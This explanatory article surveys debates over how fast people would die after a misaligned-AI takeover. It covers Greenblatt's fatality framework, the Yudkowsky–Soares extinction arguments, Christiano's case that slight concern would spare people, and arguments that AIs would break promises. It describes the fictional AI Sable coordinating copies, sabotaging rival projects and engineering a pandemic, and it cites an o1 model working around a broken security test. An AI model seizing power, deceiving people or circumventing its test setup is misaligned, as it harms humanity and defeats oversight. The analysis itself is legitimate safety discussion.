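# How Quickly People Would Die After a Loss of Control to AI

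## What the question asks and how deaths over time are counted

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain effectively all power over the future, against people's will. Researchers who think it could happen disagree about what would then happen to the world's eight billion people. Some expect everyone to be dead within days. Others expect deaths to build up over years while machines remake the Earth, or expect people to live on under AI rule and gradually stop having children. Some think most people would survive. How many people would die, and when, is a separate question from how likely a takeover is, because it assumes the takeover has happened.

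The answer has to be a curve because a single number leaves out too much. Suppose two takeovers both end in human extinction. In the first, everybody dies within a week. In the second, the AI kills nobody, but people stop having children and the last person dies of old age 300 years later. Somebody who is 30 on the day of the takeover would be dead within a week in the first case but could live to old age in the second. The time profile of deaths captures this difference by plotting the share of people the takeover has killed against the years since it happened. For the one-week extinction, the curve reaches 100 percent by day seven. For the 300-year extinction, it stays at zero even though the species ends, so births need a separate curve.

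### Takeover, indifference and hostility

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a framework for the question that Ryan Greenblatt published in September 2025 through Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation. Misaligned here means that the systems go egregiously against what their developers intended and that no other group of people controls them. The definition excludes futures in which people sell their power to AIs in deals that the AIs then largely keep, and futures in which digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share of the power.

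What happens to people after a loss of control depends partly on the AI's attitude to them. An indifferent AI gives no weight to whether people live or die. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that such an AI would kill everyone anyway, because human bodies and the human habitat contain matter and energy it could use for other things. A hostile AI wants people dead or harmed as an end in itself, so an AI that kills people only because they might fight back is not hostile in this sense. An AI could also have a small concern for people, meaning that it would spend a tiny share of all resources, such as a billionth, to keep them alive.

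Since nobody knows which kind of AI would win, estimates are usually given as expected fatalities. These are calculated by multiplying the share of people who die in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, then adding the results. For example, if there is a 25% chance that everyone dies, a 25% chance that half do, and a 50% chance that nobody does, expected fatalities are 0.25 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.5 × 0% = 37.5%. Greenblatt guesses that expected fatalities are around 50%, with literal extinction about 25% likely. The average doesn't show when people die or how the risk is spread across outcomes. It is 50% if everyone and no one dying are equally likely, and also if half of all people are certain to die.

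### Three routes to death

Greenblatt sorts the deaths by the AI's reason for causing them. The framework gives no dates for the deaths, but those caused for different reasons tend to fall in different periods.

Deaths from killing to gain or keep power would come earliest. Killing large numbers of people might make an AI's takeover more likely to succeed, or make its hold on power safer afterwards by leaving few people to threaten it. Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs would have more reason to do this, because they would struggle to secure their victory by less violent means. This category also includes people killed in earlier failed attempts, so some of these deaths can come before the takeover, to the left of zero on the graph. Most of the others would occur in the days and months around the takeover, with some continuing until people no longer pose any danger.

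People could also die as a by-product of industrial expansion, the rapid growth of AI-run mines, factories, power plants and computers, first on Earth and later in space. Greenblatt's examples include boiling the oceans, stripping the biosphere for energy and material, and taking the planet apart. Nobody would die of this on the first day, because industry on that scale does not exist yet. The deaths would begin when industrial growth exceeds what people can survive, which could be months or decades later depending on its speed. Many people could then die quite suddenly, because anything that grows by doubling does half of its total damage in the last doubling.

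The remaining reason is that the AI wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them. People appear throughout training data, so an AI could develop strong and strange preferences about them in particular. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely to be a large factor, but not negligible. This motive doesn't imply any particular timing, since a hostile AI might strike at once or wait until it had nothing to fear.

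The same attitude toward people can lead to deaths by more than one route. An indifferent AI can kill people to gain power and also through its industry. An AI with a small concern for people might kill billions to gain power, then provide shelters during the industrial expansion. Greenblatt argues that a tiny motive to spare people can justify a tiny sacrifice but is unlikely to outweigh a real improvement in the odds of winning. He has since explained that he pictured most of the deaths happening within a few years, though full extinction might take considerably longer.

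### What counts as a death, and what counts as extinction

Sufficiently advanced technology could make it unclear who counts as dead. The main difficulty is uploading, where an AI scans a person's brain and runs a digital copy of it. If the body dies, Greenblatt doesn't count this as a death when the person consented or would be fine with it on reflection, but does when it goes against their considered wishes. Drastically altering someone without informed consent also counts as a death, so if the AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, the fatality rate would be 100 percent even if every body stayed alive and healthy.

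It is hard to say whether people have died if an AI scans and uploads them without asking and they later approve. The writer Raemon raised this case in the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). An AI might decide, perhaps correctly, that it knows what people would want after a month's thought. Or it might manoeuvre them into choosing between death, physical life at a modest standard of living, and an upload with a standard of living a thousand times higher. Most people would probably take the upload. Raemon called that ambiguous consent at best, and thought most people, given their current beliefs, would consider it closer to death than to survival.

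Greenblatt was tempted to say that uploading people isn't death if they would accept it on reflection, but admitted that the question is messy. He did not think the answer changed the numbers much, because if keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources than scanning them, an AI that does anything for people will often do what they actually want. Raemon expected an AI that kept people at all to keep them mostly in digital form, because stored copies leave it more options and more parties might want them. The definition therefore matters a great deal only to those who think uploads are the most likely form of survival. Greenblatt agreed with another commenter that a copy that is paused and never runs again is a dead person.

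People also disagree about whether storing someone's brain or brain state counts as killing them, so two people could agree on every physical event and still report very different death tolls. In a 2023 exchange under Soares's post, Greenblatt did not count it as killing if an AI preserved everyone's brains and revived the people later. Soares found it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he classed such outcomes with afterlives, as something that might follow death.

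Greenblatt's 2025 definition counts an outcome as extinction if every human is dead, this happens within 300 years of the takeover, and the takeover caused it. The definition excludes cases where people make an informed decision to stop existing when they could have continued, or to change themselves into something very unlike humans. An extinction still counts if an AI later creates human-like beings with no real link to anyone now alive. The 300-year window is long enough to include some very slow extinctions. If an AI let everyone live out a normal life but prevented all births, the definition, read literally, would count that as extinction, although the AI never killed anybody. In a 2023 comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt had explicitly excluded such a case from the probability that the AI "kills" everyone.

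Other people draw the line elsewhere. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) groups outright extinction with outcomes where a tiny fraction of humanity survives in something like a zoo. A member of a team at the research institute RAND explained in Scientific American that the team looked only at the complete extinction of the species, and did not count global catastrophe or the collapse of society. The popular term "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of disaster from AI, is looser than any of these. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, so two people with the same p(doom) may expect very different numbers of deaths.

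### The people who would have died anyway

Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give United Nations figures of 63 million deaths and 132 million births for 2025, in a population of about 8.2 billion. That is some 170,000 deaths a day, or 1.2 million a week. Deaths from an AI takeover would add to this baseline, and demographers call such additional deaths excess deaths. According to Our World in Data, the COVID-19 pandemic caused around 5 million excess deaths in 2020, about 8 percent of the deaths in a normal year. A takeover that killed everyone in a week would cause nearly seven thousand times the baseline number of deaths for that week.

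Among the people alive on the day of the takeover, let D(t) be the share who are dead after t years and B(t) the share who would have been dead by then without a takeover. The excess, D(t) − B(t), works as a measure over short periods but not over long ones. Hardly anyone lives past 115, so by year 120 B(t) is practically 100 percent and the excess is close to zero whatever the AI did. The count therefore has to include when each person died and how many years of life they lost. If an AI kills a 20-year-old at once, that person loses perhaps sixty years, but if it kills them fifty years later, they lose about ten.

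The choice of baseline is debatable. A well-behaved AI might cure ageing, and compared with that outcome even a natural death at 90 is a loss. In the 2023 comments under Soares's post, Greenblatt declined to count a failure to grant immortality as killing, which keeps ordinary mortality as the baseline. Levin speaks of net fatalities because a powerful AI would also be saving many lives. By that measure, a mild takeover could in principle save more lives than it took.

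If no child were born from tomorrow on, humanity would be gone in about 120 years without anyone being killed. At today's rate, about 13 billion births would be lost in the first century, more than the number of people now living. A partial fall in births would reduce the population far more slowly. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to hold its size, and UN Geneva's *Growing or shrinking* (2024) reports that more than half of all countries are already below that. If births were at half the replacement rate everywhere, each generation would be half as large as the one before. Around 8 million people would still be left after ten generations, or roughly 300 years, so Greenblatt's time limit would pass before humanity went extinct.

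A takeover can deprive people of the rest of their own lives, the lives their descendants would have had, and power over the future. Only the loss of power occurs in every takeover, because it is part of the definition. Hypothetical cases show how widely measures of these losses can diverge.

| After the takeover | Share of living people the AI kills | Extinction within 300 years? | Future births lost |
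|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies in the first week | 100% | Yes | All |
| Half die over five years, the rest recover | 50% | No | Some |
| The AI kills nobody but prevents all births | 0% | Yes, after about 120 years | All |
| Births fall to half the replacement rate | 0% | No, millions remain | Most |
| People live and have children as before, under AI rule | 0% | No | None |

The essay *Levels of Doom* argues for treating extinction and disempowerment separately, because people who merge them find it harder to disagree about anything specific.

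### Whether the answer matters

Several people who have made estimates think the exact figure should have little effect on what people do. Greenblatt wrote that whether 25 percent or 90 percent of people die in expectation probably shouldn't alter anyone's actions much, because even a takeover without extinction would leave humanity powerless and the long-run future much worse. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, argued similarly under Soares's post. He considered the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10, 50 or 90 percent, and he cared a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, not just about whether people literally die. Levin agrees that the question doesn't guide action on most worldviews. More surprisingly, Soares agrees too, even though he expects the worst. He wrote that the fate of the survivors doesn't much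 matter next to the loss of the wider universe.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, objected in the same thread. He argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, had been telling podcast audiences that death was nearly certain. If that was false, Shulman argued, saying it would frighten people into backing a cause that its advocates supported for other reasons. Similarly, he said, climate campaigners should not claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill 100 percent of humanity.

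Soares replied that the post made a narrower claim, about what an utterly indifferent AI would do, and denied misleading anyone. He granted that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" and mean only that people would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he gave that outcome a low probability. He also didn't think that exotic possibilities, such as aliens restoring people, obliged him to soften a warning, since people who believe in heaven still warn their friends about lethal dangers. Shulman accepted the clarification and said that their remaining disagreement was about the facts.

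I think Shulman is right about the public. The difference between 25 and 90 percent matters little to someone who already regards permanent loss of power as a catastrophe, or who values the far future above all. A parent who could live with AI rule as long as the children were safe would care about the difference, because the risk of the children dying is 3.6 times as high at 90 percent as at 25.

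That audience has since become very large. In September 2026, a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed the post and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that death for everyone is overwhelmingly more likely, but that the book's title does not express complete certainty. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, also from September 2026, Christiano instead wrote that he expects superintelligence built without better alignment would mean a permanent loss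 of control, and "if that happens then most people could die." He gives no date, so a reader could take him to mean within a week or over a century.

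## The view that everyone dies early

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect misaligned superintelligence to kill every human being quickly. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. By superintelligence they mean AI that beats every human at almost every mental task. They think current training methods would give such a system strange goals in which people have no place. In their descriptions, human extinction takes anywhere from one second to about three years, and their reasons for expecting it don't all imply the same speed.

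### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

Soares's argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* begins with the energy stored in the living world. He estimated that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warned that he was quoting the figure from memory. An indifferent AI could use this energy to think faster or launch space probes sooner. Probes launched sooner could reach more galaxies, because distant galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands.

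Soares argues that the AI could take the asteroids, the Sun and the biosphere, so being able to mine asteroids wouldn't give it a reason to leave Earth alone. An indifferent AI would consider only whether the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect.

An AI would gain very little energy by harvesting the living world. By Soares's figure, the living world holds about ten days' worth of the sunlight that falls on it. Earth catches roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so the Sun gives off that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. The AI's first machines might also do better building solar collectors than clearing forests, which would delay the harvest. A completely indifferent AI would still harvest the living world eventually, so the argument shows that people would die, but not that they would die early.

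An AI could also kill everyone just by taking the Sun's light. Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors and left no gap for Earth, or if it took the Sun apart for fuel. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that it wouldn't leave a gap. But the AI would have to build the collectors first, and people could go on living until it had built most of them.

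The AI has a reason to act at once, because people who have just built one superintelligence could build a rival. Soares grants that humanity alone might pose no threat to the AI, but a second superintelligence might. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to catch every secret attempt. Carl Shulman disagreed in the comments, arguing that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies, and could also run the human habitat. An AI could also confiscate the advanced chips and the factories that make them. The threat of a rival is therefore a reason to kill everyone only if the AI is too weak, or in too much of a hurry, to stop people from building one without killing them.

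Soares calls the outcome overdetermined, meaning that there is more than one sufficient reason for it, so the argument can survive some mistakes. If the biosphere turned out not to be worth harvesting, for example, people would still die when the sunlight stopped. But all the reasons assume that the AI is indifferent to people, so having several doesn't help if that assumption is wrong. An AI that cared slightly about people could leave the biosphere alone, let some light through and post guards.

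### What happened to the horses

People keep huge numbers of cows, which might suggest that a superior intelligence has no need to get rid of an inferior one. Soares replies that people can't yet turn a cow's ingredients into anything more useful to them than a cow. If they learn to grow meat in laboratories, the cow population might collapse. The horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and the horses that no longer have an economic use are still here because some people like having them around.

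An AI might trade with people for a while in the same way, because they have skills and factories that it lacks. Once it could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that works for nothing, it would have no more reason to trade. People would then survive only if the AI enjoyed having them around more than anything it could make out of them. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares's two central claims are that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

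The analogy with horses shows why usefulness is poor protection, but it is a poor basis for predicting when people would die. Nobody set out to exterminate horses. Their numbers fell over decades, partly because owners bred fewer replacements, and there are still many horses today. If an AI treated people as people treated horses, most of those alive at the takeover might die of old age. Early deaths would require a further cause, such as people being a threat or living on top of something the AI has an urgent use for.

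Soares thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky explain why. Even if one of an AI's millions of preferences were for "free people getting what they want", and it spent a billionth of the universe's resources on that, they doubt the result would be good, because preferences interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise alter humanity first. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares compared this to dogs. People valued wolves a little, but they preferred an animal that wasn't quite a wolf, so they bred wolves into dogs.

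However, dogs are numerous and breeding them drove no species extinct, so the example supports a prediction of a grim future for humanity better than one of extinction. Ryan Greenblatt's definition would count living people as dead if an AI drastically altered them against their will, but an AI that changed humanity only through breeding would not need to kill anyone now alive.

### From one second to three years

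In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a sufficiently capable AI looks at least as deadly as a scenario in which everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". He meant this as a lower bound on how badly people would lose. If a human writer can think of a way for an AI to win that completely, a much more capable AI should be able to do at least as well. He wasn't forecasting that the deaths would take exactly one second. On a graph of deaths over time, the scenario would be a vertical step from zero to 100 percent, possibly after a period in which the AI prepared unnoticed.

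He showed little interest in partial death tolls. In the same essay, he wrote that he would accept an AI that could carry out one crucial engineering task if it had a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought practically all the difficulty was in getting any survivors.

The research group AI Impacts objected that an AI which killed everyone at once, in a society like today's, would probably doom itself too. The fictional scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this problem, because its AI still needs people at first and kills them in stages. The AI is called Sable, and the company that trains it is called Galvanic. These are the main intervals, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

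| Point in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Days after the key training run | Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and its copies begin to coordinate |
| Roughly the next five months | Sable gathers resources and influence, then turns to sabotaging rival AI projects |
| Shortly afterwards | A pandemic engineered by Sable breaks out |
| Six months after the outbreak | 10 percent of the world's population is dead |
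| One year later | The illness returns despite treatment, and robots start to replace dead workers |
| Another year later | The narrator tells the reader that they are ill too |
| Three years after Sable emerged from the laboratory | Sable redesigns itself and becomes a superintelligence, while a dwindling population still helps to run the infrastructure |
| After that | Sable takes about a week to make a technological breakthrough, and the remaining people die |

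Ten percent of today's population is more than 800 million people, about 26 times as many as would normally die in six months. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own video version confirms that the deaths come in several waves, because Sable needs some people to maintain its data centres. The share of people who have died rises as robots take over the work, then jumps to 100 percent when Sable no longer needs anyone.

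Year zero is hard to place on this curve. If the takeover happens when Sable becomes a superintelligence, hundreds of millions of people have already died. If it happens when people lose any real ability to resist, which could be within months of the outbreak, most of the deaths come afterwards.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the superintelligence would probably kill the last survivors on purpose. If it didn't, its industry would kill them by heating the planet, destroying crops or blocking the sunlight. In the story, its factories may double as often as once an hour. At that rate there would be more than 16 million times as many after a day, so even accidental deaths would follow quickly.

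*Resources for Part II* says that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and that the outcome is easier to foresee than the path because many paths lead to it. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* calls the story "especially slow and comprehensible" among the plausible ones, a pace chosen partly for the reader's sake. It adds that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the opening straight to the final stage. That would remove the years of illness and leave a flat line followed by a sudden step, much like Yudkowsky's picture from 2022. Three years is therefore near the slow end of what the authors consider plausible. They are more committed to the last stage, which *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes as their "actual best guess" about what physics allows.

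Soares left the pace open in October 2025 as well. He told Clearer Thinking that events might reach a critical point within a month of AI learning to automate AI research, "or maybe not", and that his argument doesn't depend on a single decisive day. He described people dying as a side effect of the AI's building work, like ants under a skyscraper. If people die that way, the timing depends on how fast the AI can build.

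### Why a bargain struck beforehand would not hold

While an AI is still weak enough to shut down, people might try to secure their survival by agreeing to let it grow in return for a share of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that this would fail. They think a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promise, since nobody could punish it for breaking its word, and that it would probably lack anything like human honour.

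People who hold this view regard honour as an accident of human evolution. A reputation for keeping promises is useful over a lifetime of repeated dealings, but evolution couldn't easily produce people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake, so it produced a general dislike of cheating. AI training works differently and would be unlikely to produce the same dislike. Even humans often break their promises when they become much stronger than the other side. European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

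The argument also covers a case in which both sides badly want a deal. A careful laboratory has an AI, and a reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and that AI. Even if the laboratory's AI could bind its future self, people couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. The AI could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they would have no way to know whether the tools worked.

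Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the seller wants $8,000. A buyer who can't tell whether the car works should pay only if the chance that it does is at least 80 percent. Even that calculation is unsafe, because a clever seller who notices the buyer's ignorance will offer a broken car.

The young AI might be sincere and still be unable to commit its later self to a deal, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. The authors accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable people, but they expect this to break down as the AI becomes superintelligent.

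Some agents can make binding deals with each other, and the prisoner's dilemma from game theory illustrates what people would miss if they couldn't. Two prisoners must each decide whether to inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves two years. If both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Informing saves a prisoner a year whatever the other does, so both inform, and each serves a year more than if both had stayed silent.

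In 2014, MIRI researchers studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even when their code is written in different languages. Two superintelligences might be able to trust each other in a similar way. People can't read an AI's mind well enough to check whether it would keep its word to them, so an AI gains nothing from being the kind that would.

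The philosopher Will MacAskill is more hopeful about contracts. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to their interview, MacAskill proposed paying AIs for their work, training them to be very averse to risk, and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. Such institutions could influence an AI that still has something to lose, and might help prevent a takeover. After a takeover, no court could enforce the contracts, so they would protect people only if the AI valued keeping its promises or expected some other powerful party to care whether it did.

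### What the reviewers dispute

Kelsey Piper reviewed the book for The Argument in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* and agreed with about half of it. She says Yudkowsky and Soares argue openly for three premises: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Piper thinks the case also needs two premises that they barely defend. One is that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence without long-term goals, such as a vastly better ChatGPT that only answers questions. The other is that there is no point in waiting for more warning signs.

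The book argues that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things, and that AI companies are deliberately building agents that pursue goals. On waiting, Soares told Clearer Thinking that human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, yet only humans have walked on the Moon. Ability can rise sharply past a threshold, he said, and nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are. Piper was not persuaded, and thought the weakest part of the argument was the idea that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight.

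These two premises concern whether a takeover happens. Piper's view of what would follow is close to the authors'. They convinced her that most things a superintelligence might do would kill everyone as a side effect, but she remained unsure whether training could shape an AI's goals well enough to prevent this. That uncertainty also applies to the expected death toll, since partly successful training might produce an AI that takes power but spares people.

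A reviewer for The Spectator called the argument urgent but "not well developed" in *The end is nigh*. In a review for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Jakub Kraus says he thinks nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

Kraus objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between AI training and evolution, because evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes. Kraus adds that AI might help engineers solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to find the solution would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right.

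Kraus also finds it implausible that people in the story fail to recognize the danger and act on it. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet there is no meaningful AI regulation and nobody suspects that an AI caused the pandemic. Real regulation has already gone further than in the story, since the European Union has an AI Act in force. The authors respond to hopes of a public awakening by saying that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus thinks a claim that broad would need a book of its own.

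Kraus's doubts about whether an AI could win have the most bearing on when people would die. He argues that a superhuman intelligence would still need experiments, and he suspects that inventing microscopic self-replicating factories could be hard even for an AI somewhat smarter than people. Billions of other capable AI agents might also stand in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that people wouldn't be able to steer those agents, which might cooperate with one another and leave people out. As for experiments, they expect a superintelligence to rely on simulations, learn far more from existing data than people do, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

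Neither side can settle how much time this would save, because no superintelligence exists to observe. If the breakthrough that takes Sable a week took a real AI ten years, people could remain useful to it for much longer. Even in the story, Sable keeps some people alive for as long as it needs them to maintain its machines.

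## The view that a little concern is enough to keep people alive

An AI that had no use for people could still keep them alive if it cared about them very slightly, because it would give up almost nothing by sparing them. Paul Christiano made this case in 2023, in a comment on Soares's post about why an indifferent AI would kill everyone. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He argued that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh so small a gain, so the outcome would depend on whether the AI had such a preference.

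A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people would spend much more than that on aims such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI that gave humanity as much consideration as people give those gods would care enough to save it, however badly misaligned it was in other ways.

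Christiano still put the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50 percent, mostly because AIs might fight each other or might be too weak to win without killing people. He also allowed that AIs might have other reasons to kill people, such as wanting Earth in particular for a giant data centre. He thought each of these was more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it didn't care about them. If he is right, anyone who lives through the takeover and any war between AIs has a fair chance of surviving afterwards.

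### What it would cost to spare people

For the AI, the main drawback of keeping people alive is delay. Industry growing at full speed would wreck the human habitat, so an AI that wanted people to live would have to slow that growth or shelter them. Christiano expected the delay to be closer to a month than a year. If industry grows as fast as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, he thought, it would be hours or days.

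Delay matters to an ambitious AI because the expanding universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calculated that light leaving Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, a range that contains about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which is roughly one part in 5 billion, or some three galaxies. Waiting a million years would lose only 0.02 percent, and Ord saw little cause to rush.

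Greenblatt has guessed at the price of several ways to keep people alive. He gave the cost of uploading as a share of resources, and the other costs as delays that he thought the AI would probably not exceed. Ord's rate puts them all on the same scale:

| What the AI preserves | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People as uploads only | About two days | 1 in a trillion | 0.02 |
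| People's bodies, in shelters | One month | 1 in 60 billion | 0.25 |
| Earth as a place to live | Three years | 1 in 1.7 billion | 9 |

The AI could grow at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then move people into them, pausing if necessary so that the environment didn't kill them first, and resume growing. Sparing Earth would take longer because the AI would have to do more of its early building in space. Giving people a star of their own would take one star out of some two billion trillion from the AI, far less than the 25 billion or so it would lose from a month's delay.

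These estimates assume that an AI loses galaxies only to the expansion of the universe. Suppose instead that alien civilisations start out a billion light years apart on average, spread at close to the speed of light, and keep whatever they reach first. A year's delay would then lose about one part in 300 million. Shelters would use up one part in 4 billion and sparing Earth about one part in 100 million, so an AI willing to give up a billionth would build the shelters but not spare Earth.

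### A little sunlight

Some supporters of faster AI development make a simpler argument for optimism, that the solar system is so big that superintelligences won't need anything from Earth. Yudkowsky answered them in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of $170 billion, the fortune of the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. Likewise, an AI with no interest in life on Earth would close the gap, because leaving it open would make the AI slightly worse off.

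People might hope to trade for the sunlight. Since Ricardo, economists have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while the other needs 10 hours for either batch. If each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, the first country needs 26 hours without trade and the second needs 50. If the first bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

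The arithmetic assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that the stronger country gains more from the weaker one's work than it would from taking its land, which is why Europeans could take land from Native Americans they might have traded with. Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if he valued it that much and couldn't get one for less. A superintelligence could probably use Earth's sunlight to make more of what it wants than people could, so people would have nothing to offer that was worth as much to it as the sunlight they would use.

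Yudkowsky also had to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. He argued that if an AI escaped and used only one solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another AI. He also thinks that training AI on hard problems makes it persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model launched a new copy of the program and made it reveal the answer. Even an AI that preferred to minimize its effort might build a more ambitious one to do its work. A single ambitious AI would be enough to use up the sunlight, unless the others stopped it.

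This argument defeats the claim that the solar system's size protects people from an AI that doesn't care about them. It doesn't show that AIs won't care, which Yudkowsky explicitly left for a separate argument. Arnault can easily afford a $77 cookie, so whether he buys one depends almost entirely on whether he wants it and hardly at all on how rich he is.

Christiano's argument still holds, because he never relied on size alone. Yudkowsky's own figures show how little energy a slightly caring AI would need to give up. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 gigawatts, which is a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. On the scale of Arnault's fortune, that is about a thirtieth of a cent. Growing the food would take more energy, but still far less than the equivalent of $77.

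The analogy also makes refusal look more natural than it has to be, because billions of people would like $77 and paying all of them would cost Arnault more than three times what he owns. Vladimir Nesov, in the comments on his essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), argued that humanity's case is different because humanity as a whole stands out and preserving it would take little of an AI's resources. Another commenter noted that billionaires sometimes spend money on things of no use to them. Jeff Bezos had the engines of Apollo 11's rocket raised from the seabed and gave them to the Smithsonian. But people might not get to choose what an AI preserved of them, just as the public didn't get to choose what Bezos gave.

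### A share of wealth or a price

An AI that cares slightly about people might devote a small share of its resources to them, or it might value them so little that it always chooses something else. People would survive only in the first case. A commenter on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* explained the difference with fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit money on apples. An AI could similarly like having people around but never give up a galaxy for them. Its slight concern would then save nobody unless it also wanted variety or valued each extra galaxy less than the last.

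Greenblatt replied that he would call this a slight preference, not slight caring. An AI that cares slightly, in his sense, will give up a billionth or a trillionth of everything it has, even after it learns how much it could do with that share.

Suppose two AIs each expect to get 20 billion galaxies, and both would say they would rather people lived. To keep people alive, the first will give up a billionth of whatever it gets. That is 20 galaxies, more than enough to cover the nine it would lose by sparing Earth. The second will give up at most a million stars. It would lose 25 billion stars, 25,000 times its limit, by delaying a month for shelters. Even uploading everyone would use up 2 billion, so it lets everyone die.

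The size of the reachable universe matters only for the second AI. If there were ten times as many reachable stars, a delay would lose ten times as many. The first AI would then be willing to give up ten times as many, while the second AI's limit would stay the same. Nesov uses a 2013 estimate of 4 billion reachable galaxies instead of Ord's 20 billion. Even with that lower figure, providing the shelters would mean losing 5 billion stars, 5,000 times as many as the second AI would give up.

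Greenblatt thinks the first kind of caring is fairly natural, because people have it. Even people with quite utilitarian views, he wrote, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or wipe out aliens for their belongings when sparing them would take so few resources. They care about beings who already exist as well as how matter ends up arranged. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the beings already using that matter.

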